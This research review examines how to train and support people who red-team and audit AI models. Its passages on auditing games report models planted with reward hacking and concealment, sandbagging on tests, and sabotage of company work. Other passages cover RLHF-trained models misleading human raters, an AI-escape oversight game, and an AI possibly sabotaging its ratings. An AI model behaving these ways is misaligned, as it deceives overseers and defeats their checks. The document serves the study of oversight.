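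Lay people may notice problems that arise in ordinary use. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to produce it, and that most safety research overlooks this case. But the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) rarely drew on research about users, and often tested a product only just before release. Recruiting some of the charity's tenants could help fill this gap, though it is unknown whether they would find problems that specialists miss.

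OpenAI briefs its outside red-teamers on what the model can do, what safeguards it has, how to use the interface, which risks matter most and how to record results. Some briefs are open-ended, while others specify the areas to test, who might cause harm and how to present the findings. Red-teamers usually record the exchange, the type of problem, how serious it is and why they think so.

A structured brief seems better for newcomers, because the supervisor can see which areas they covered and what they missed there. The written reasons also help with teaching, because a trainee who rates a dangerous answer as minor needs different help from one who never came across it.

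Microsoft's red team is also working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines resemble teaching material, with examples of acceptable and risky responses and the harm each kind might do. This approach is promising because labelled examples taught people to recognise AI-written text better than written instructions did. Microsoft also offers *AI Red Teaming 101*, a video series for a wider audience of security staff, engineers and business leaders. Someone still needs to test whether viewers find more problems afterwards.

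Neither Ahmad and colleagues nor Bullwinkel and colleagues describe pairing novices with experienced staff. The nearest thing is OpenAI's suggestion that an internal team look at a model first and advise outside red-teamers on where to focus. Pairing would resemble direct supervision in clinical training. It would make sense because a supervisor who sees only the final report can't tell whether a search that found nothing was done well.

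Even experienced staff may soon need help. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge the risk of an answer.

### Care for people exposed to disturbing material

Red-teamers, like content moderators, may see a great deal of violent, hateful or sexual material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that they also face the strain of helping to create it, often by playing a role in a conversation with the model. Interviews for *AURA* (2024) suggest that as people get better at making a model produce harmful output, they can feel worse about having done it. One worker found it reassuring to use prompts from a prepared list and think, "okay, I didn't come up with this."

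*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early exercise whose organisers took several precautions after interviewing people who protect workers from harmful content. They warned participants about what they might see, encouraged breaks, and let reviewers preview a conversation and skip it. They also paid for time instead of results, because quotas can add to stress. Participants generally said they enjoyed the work.

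*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds monitoring people's mood and letting them choose topics they can tolerate. OpenAI's list includes informed consent, fair pay and mental health support, and Microsoft's includes procedures that let people stop when they need to. Many of these measures come from content moderation, so they may not fully address the strain of helping to create the material.

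Graded exposure could conflict with these precautions. If trainees must find a set number of failures to advance, the requirement works like a quota, and those who skip a distressing topic may fall behind. A trainer can avoid this by making tasks harder without making them more distressing. For instance, trainees can practise finding subtle failures in bad financial advice and choose later whether to work on violent material, and they shouldn't lose a promotion if they decline.

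### Auditing exercises with planted flaws

A planted flaw in a model may affect thousands of conversations or only a few, whereas a planted error in a draft reply is a single false sentence. In 2025, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a planted flaw. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They explain that the model had learned to exploit mistakes in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

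Later exercises included models without flaws, so auditors could also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by AISI, the research group FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic. The auditors had to identify models that were sandbagging, or hiding their true ability during a test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran another exercise at Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). Its flawed models sometimes sabotaged the company's work and had not been trained to conceal it.

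| Exercise | Auditors | Models | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, practice game | One team of three or four | Five simple models, two of them flawed | 40 person-hours | Missed one of the two flawed models |
| Sandbagging, final game, first phase | One team of three or four | Five harder models, two of them flawed | 160 person-hours | One of five right |
| Sandbagging, final game, second phase | One team of three or four | The same five models, with permission to train them further | 80 person-hours | Two of five right |
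| Overt sabotage | One experienced researcher with an AI agent | Five models, three of them flawed | Under two hours | Five of five right |

The sandbagging game looks a little like graded exposure, since the auditors practised on simple models and learned the results before moving on to harder ones. They then did very badly in the first phase of the final game, when they suspected all three sound models and confidently described a sandbagging model as "the only model that should be deployed". They had relied mainly on reading transcripts and prompting the models. The opposing team had given some of the sound models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to attract suspicion.

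The practice may still have been useful. It was meant to check the procedure, not to train anyone, and there was no unpractised team for comparison. Luck also matters a great deal with only five models. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. But the game does show that auditors who do reasonably well on simple models can fail on harder ones, which is a reason to test them again at each stage.

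In the second phase, the auditors identified a flawed model that they had previously cleared. Nobody had told them how accurate their earlier results were, so the improvement came from being able to train the models, or perhaps from the extra time. They didn't have time to apply the new method to every model. Taylor and colleagues think doing so would probably have exposed the second flawed model. Part of an auditor's skill is therefore choosing which checks to make in limited time.

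The sabotage exercise had a much better result. The auditor was a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, which probably helped, but the flaws were also much easier to see, so we can't tell how much the experience mattered. Treutlein and colleagues report that an AI agent held about 2,100 test conversations and summarised them, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the individual conversations that had scored highest for bad behaviour. A trainer could teach novices to check the records behind a summary, and could plant flaws that the summary leaves out.

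### Whether auditors improve with practice

Only one exercise seems to have measured whether auditors improve from one case to the next. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an experienced researcher carry out AI safety projects honestly, then repeat most of them with deliberate flaws that led to a wrong conclusion. This produced 10 honest research records and 12 flawed ones.

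Twenty-five people with varying experience each audited one to ten records, for a total of 104 audits. They knew that about half of the records were flawed. They had 90 minutes of working time per record, two reports from an AI auditor, further AI help if they wanted it, and permission to run experiments. After each audit, they learned whether the record was flawed and, if so, what the flaws were. Reviewers practicing on planted errors would get much the same feedback.

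The auditors flagged 30 of 55 flawed records (55%) and 17 of 49 honest ones (35%), counting a stated chance of sabotage of at least 50% as a flag. Their d′ was about 0.5, less than half that of the experts who checked an AI's scores of teaching videos. If half of the records were flawed, a record that an auditor didn't flag would still have a 41% chance of being flawed.

The auditors were even less successful at explaining what was wrong. They fully identified 17% of the flaws in the records they saw and partly identified another 9%. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same serious flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two serious flaws.

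Auditors showed no clear improvement with practice, either in the share of major flaws they identified or in the accuracy of their probabilities. This is disappointing because one researcher had planted all the flaws, so the auditors could have learned that person's habits. But many people did only a few audits, and the records they saw early and late differed in difficulty, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain.

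Feedback on one project may also not help much with the next. An auditor who learns that a researcher omitted an important test from one study still has to work out which test is missing from another. Trainers would have to turn the feedback into a general check, such as listing the expected tests before reading a report.

Fifteen auditors described their experience in machine learning and AI safety, and neither kind predicted how many major flaws they found. This is weak evidence, because some experience levels had only one or two people. Shenoy and colleagues think people with more experience in AI safety research might still do significantly better.

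Auditors in the exercise wrote down their suspicions after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. They had fully identified 22 flaws after 30 minutes, but only 13 of those were still fully identified in the final reports. Inconsistent grading might explain part of this, but some auditors seem to have found the right answer and then rejected it. A trainer could ask auditors to record why they drop each suspicion, and go over those reasons with them once they know the actual flaws.

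Pooling auditors' findings and using AI models are alternatives to training. With half credit for partial answers, a single auditor scored 22%, and the combined findings of two auditors would have scored 34% if someone could pick out the correct ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37% on its own, without running any experiments. With only ten projects, though, its lead over individual people could be due to chance. Three newer AI models each fully identified at least one flaw that no person had even partly identified, and people fully identified one that no AI had.

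There is even less evidence on how red-teamers learn. The 2022 exercise estimated how effective each participant was, but the estimates don't show whether experience or training caused the differences between participants. No published study appears to have compared novice and experienced red-teamers on the same task, or randomly assigned people to training and then counted the failures they found.

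### Flawed models as graded practice

AuditBench could provide practice material for auditors. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. Four models share each behaviour but differ in how they were trained to have it and to not admit to it. An AI agent found some behaviours far more easily than others. Using ordinary chat alone, it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions were also easier to audit than those trained on example conversations.

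A trainer could use these results as a first guess at the order of difficulty. People may find different behaviours hard, so the trainer should check the order with a few newcomers. The person who planted the flaws may also be able to help predict difficulty. In Shenoy and colleagues' exercise, the researcher rated how easy each flawed record would be to audit, and the ratings had a 0.53 correlation with how well people did. There were only 11 rated records, but no auditor found any of the flaws in the ones the researcher expected to be hardest.

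Trainees might begin with a flaw that isn't concealed, then look for concealed ones, and eventually audit models that have harmless oddities but no flaw. The exercises should include some ordinary, sound models from the start, or trainees will learn to expect a flaw in every model. After each exercise, the supervisor would review how the trainee searched as well as the verdict. No organisation seems to have tested a sequence like this on people.

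The 56 practice models give each trainee only about 14 fresh exercises. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a post by Anthropic researchers, points out that people can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer. A trainee who has found one model's secret loyalty will look for it in the other three versions. The trainer also has to keep some behaviours back for the final test. The post adds that behaviours researchers plant may differ from those that arise on their own, so success in these games may not carry over to real audits.

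Time is an even tighter limit. Confirming that someone's catch rate is above 80% can take about 62 test errors. Reviewing 62 flawed research records at 90 minutes each would take 93 hours, without counting any honest ones. Auditing 62 flawed models at the pace of the first phase of the final sandbagging game would take nearly 2,000 person-hours, about a year's work for one person. Organisations will therefore have to use a handful of games to decide whether to trust an auditor. They should give considerable weight to how the auditor searched, including what they chose to check, which suspicions they dropped and why, and whether they disclosed what they had no time to examine.

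## Whether reviewing skill carries over to stronger models

Someone who learns to audit or review today's models will be working on different ones within months. A course is worthwhile only if what it teaches still works on the next model and people keep the skill between courses. Models may also become so much more capable than reviewers that even a well-trained reviewer adds nothing.

### Cues that expire and habits that don't

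Some of what reviewers learn is about one particular model, such as that its wording turns vague when it gets a rule wrong. A trainee who has learned to check vague sentences first may do worse than a newcomer on a model whose errors are worded as precisely as its correct statements.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a stronger model can supply even when its answer is wrong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 AI models as authors with 15 as checkers. The checkers accepted most right answers whichever model wrote them, but they rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models. Weak models made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which a checker can notice without knowing the subject. If people resemble these checkers, a course built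 on a weak model's mistakes will teach them to look for contradictions that a stronger model seldom makes.

Other habits, such as comparing an answer's inputs with the conditions in the question, should work on any model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, and two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On another problem, a much stronger agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a related paper instead of the data specified in the question. The paper describes the stronger agent's errors as subtle and some of the weaker agents' errors as obvious to an expert. A reviewer who compared inputs with conditions could have caught the errors on both problems.

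Habits of this kind include checking sources, recomputing the answer, and committing to an answer before reading the model's. Some evidence supports each, but none of it comes from people who switched to a stronger model.

The best evidence on checking sources comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. People recruited online used web searches to judge whether sentences from Gemini models were accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave, after the same pool of people had done more of this work. That is a large gain without a course. But the study had no unpractised comparison group, and weaker raters may have dropped out. Both waves also used sentences from the same set, so the gain might not carry over to a new model.

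Recomputing an answer works only for people who can do the task, and the Estonian students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers to maths puzzles mostly couldn't. Answering before seeing the AI's answer probably also helps only if the reviewer has some basis for an answer. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people decide before they saw an AI's advice could reduce over-reliance. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment gave probabilities before they read GPT-4's answers, and they still did no better than if they had accepted everything.

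I expect these habits to transfer better than cues about a model's style, but that is a guess. Calibration training also seemed general, yet it carried over to only some tasks. Whenever an organisation changes models, it could test transfer by having some newcomers practise on the old model's drafts and others on the new model's, then testing both groups on fresh drafts from the new model. If both groups did equally well, the old practice material would still be usable.

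### How oversight gets harder as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If G is the overseer's rating at a game and H is the opponent's, then

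chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues assume that a player's rating at a game depends on its general ability in three stages. Below some level of general ability, the player can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, the rating rises linearly with general ability. At a still higher level, the rating stops rising because the player can't get any better at the game, as in noughts and crosses.

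They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general ability was 400 points above the overseer's. The estimates allow for oversight in several steps, with trusted models overseeing slightly stronger ones, which then oversee even stronger ones.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two debaters' answers | 51.7% |
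| Mafia | Work out, with the other villagers, which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would succeed 50% of the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much training might help. Suppose a reviewer is 400 points behind a model at a particular kind of checking, and therefore succeeds 9% of the time. A course that adds 100 points would raise this to 15%. But the course raises skill only once while models keep improving, and if the next model is 100 points better at hiding errors, the reviewer is back at 9%.

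The percentages are only a rough guide because the overseers were AI models rather than people, the games were simple, and the researchers extrapolated from fitted lines. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better mainly because their hidden code worked more often. When a backdoor worked, stronger attackers were no better at getting it past the inspector.

How the game works may matter as much as the size of the gap between reviewer and model. In the main debate experiment, better judges won more often, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing from their extra capability. Extra skill therefore helps a judge more there than in a game where the opponent benefits more from added capability. Some reviewing tasks may also have a ceiling on how hard a stronger model can make them. For example, checking whether a quotation appears in a statute is no harder when a stronger model supplies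 it. Judging whether the statute applies to a particular tenant has no such ceiling, since a better model can make a wrong interpretation more persuasive.

Training methods can widen the gap too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge the model's answers to questions about stories and its solutions to programming problems. The training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs.

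Those models are long obsolete, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether explanations from seven models, on five sets of questions, helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Larger models and further training gave far more accurate answers, but the explanations were no more helpful, and sometimes less, particularly when the answer was wrong. Rewriting the explanations in another style didn't help, and neither did having them express well-calibrated confidence. AI models did most of the rating, but a small study with people supported the result.

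This gives some empirical support to Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training leaves behind the errors people are worst at catching. Users aren't necessarily worse off, because a model with fewer errors is better even if the remaining ones are no easier to catch. But the reviewer catches fewer errors per hour.

### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

On some tasks, experts' solutions are no longer a reliable standard for judging answers. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent in Chandra and colleagues' study, solved 49 of the 50 physics problems at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. At first, the researchers marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every such case, the model's answer was right.

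Older tests have the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 230 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. An audit of 98 apparent model failures traced 86 to errors in the test, 4 to the grading and 8 to the models. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%. In a second test, on condensed matter physics, 30 of 50 expert-written questions contained errors.

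Only 8 of those 98 failures were genuine errors. A course that used all 98 as natural errors would have marked trainees down for accepting sound answers, and its feedback would have taught them to distrust good reasoning. The mislabeled answers would also have made any measurement of trainees' catch rates unreliable.

The experts were still useful because they could recognise their own mistakes once a disagreement drew their attention to them, which is much easier than noticing an error unprompted. Trainers can use disagreement in the same way. If a strong model or several good trainees disagree with the answer key, a second expert should rework the case before anyone loses marks. This won't find mistakes that the expert and the model both make, because those produce no disagreement.

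### Whether the skill lasts

A reviewer who relies on AI every day might get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, is the best-known evidence of this in medicine. It covered 19 doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI before and after its use became routine, 1,443 in all. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

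The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected at most a small effect, because every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher. Regression to the mean could explain some of that difference, since a centre with an unusually high early rate will tend to have a lower one later even if nothing has changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because a single before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The patients or the workload may have changed along with the technology.

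A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
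|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once they no longer had it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they first used it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies got different results because they tested the doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did the examinations without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the loss may be a habit of waiting for the AI that fades once doctors stop using it.

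The Norwegian trial is not conclusive either. Its uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Those doctors were also still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Neither study measured how often doctors caught the AI's mistakes, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

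People who learn with AI from the start may never acquire the skill at all. In *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) call this "never-skilling" and distinguish it from deskilling, the loss of an ability someone once had. They argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when AI carries out a task completely on its own. The Polish result, if it holds up, counts against this, because the AI there only assisted. Their warning about never-skilling seems more important for novice reviewers. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so their results can't show what happens to someone who has never worked without AI.

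Neither colonoscopy study tested refresher training, the obvious remedy, and no trial seems to have tested it on people who review AI output. The closest established practice is the recurrent training that airport X-ray screeners receive. Reviewers could combine the "AI-off" exercises that Raka and colleagues propose with fresh planted errors. If Pedersen and colleagues are right about the timing, a short break from AI might be enough to restore unaided skill. The charity could test this by randomly giving half its reviewers a monthly session without AI and comparing how well both halves answer tenants' questions unaided six months later.

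### The case for buying tools instead

Training reviewers looks like a poor investment if their skills fade and each new model makes the work harder. An AI assistant improves whenever its underlying model does, and an organisation can give it to every reviewer on the same day. Reviewers don't have to finish a course first or unlearn earlier lessons.

The results can also be good. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI assistant for courts in Los Angeles. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the court may issue a default judgment. Staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements, but they have only about four minutes per case. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it altogether.

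The assistant reads the case files, recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and cites the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, and the researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate (5.3 percentage points) and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. If court staff saved the same share of the four minutes they spend on each request, they would save about 500 hours a year on 30,000 requests.

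We can calculate the measures used for reviewers from the results for the seven requirements. Here, a flag is a judgment that a requirement was not met.

| Reviewer | Defects caught, of 89 | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 67 (75%) | 11% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 88% |
| Students with the assistant | 75 (84%) | 6% | 2.6 | 0.3 | 94% |
| Approves everything | 0 (0%) | 0% | – | – | 94% |

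The assistant made students better at telling defective claims from sound ones without making them more suspicious. Few interventions on reviewers have done this so clearly. The benefit doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because a student who approved every claim would have scored as well as the assisted group.

Machine-checkable output could remove even more of the reviewer's work. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer checks every step, and nobody has to search a long proof for a subtle error. Two of the AI results that Chandra and colleagues cite, on the equations of fluid flow and on percolation (how connected clusters form in a random network), come with formal proofs. At the charity, the model could output the type of tenancy, the date of the notice and the rule it used, and an ordinary program could calculate the deadline. That would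 be far more reliable than teaching people to notice a wrong date.

I think this argument justifies moving money from courses to tools wherever a tool can settle the question.

### Why someone still has to judge the assistant

In the legal trial, though, both groups first had 80 minutes of training from a course designed with a court attorney, including practice on acceptable and unacceptable cases. The trial therefore measured what the assistant added to training and did not compare the two. Nobody knows whether untrained students would have used the assistant as effectively.

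The students also contributed less than the headline result suggests. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time and students using it were right 94% of the time, a difference that may be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided. A reviewer who raises a good assistant's accuracy by one percentage point is worth paying for only if the errors they correct include serious ones.

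Jain and colleagues found a better way to divide the work. Their AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, well ahead of the people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, accuracy reached 91.3%. (Some of the last gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.)

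People's accuracy depended heavily on what the assistant showed them. On sentences where the AI was unsure, people who saw only its evidence were right 79.3% of the time when its hidden verdict was right, against 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. By the later wave, the raters were more practised and the evidence no longer helped them, while showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered their accuracy. An organisation that trains its reviewers may therefore have to redesign its assistant, and the reverse is probably true too.

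The division of labour also leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked. We can calculate from these figures that about 167 sentences still had a wrong verdict under the best arrangement, and that nobody checked about 125 of those because the AI was confident. As with drafts that a panel of models rates green, someone has to keep checking a sample of the confident verdicts, and decide whether the threshold for human review is still right when a new model arrives.

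A reviewer's habits can determine whether assistance works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second criticised it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where the judge approved between 7 and 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked far less once it had a critique to read, relying on the critique instead of verifying it.

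This is only a hypothesis about people, because the evidence covers just five combinations and no human judges. But it resembles what happened to Jain and colleagues' raters, and a trainer could work on it. Trainees should learn to ask what the assistant looked at when they read that it found no problems.

Machine-checked output leaves a similar job for people. A computer can confirm that a proof follows from its assumptions, but someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians wanted to know. Software tests check only what their authors thought of. In Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game, for example, an attack succeeded only if the program passed all its original tests. The charity's deadline calculator would give a precise but wrong answer if the model had misread the type of tenancy.

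Jain and colleagues give two further reasons to keep people involved. A capable enough AI might sabotage its ratings, so people need a way to check it that doesn't depend on its honesty. People are also the source of information about what they value, and their values change. A good enough model could perhaps predict what people would say without asking them, but somebody would have to compare its predictions with what people actually say before relying on them.

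Before the charity adopts a new assistant, the lawyer could give it a set of drafts with known answers and have reviewers check the same drafts with and without its help. Elasky and colleagues propose a similar audit for AI judges. The lawyer would check whether the assistant catches errors that the reviewers miss, and whether the reviewers still open the statute when it reports no errors. If it catches more errors but the reviewers stop opening the statute, the charity needs to train them to use the assistant before adopting it.
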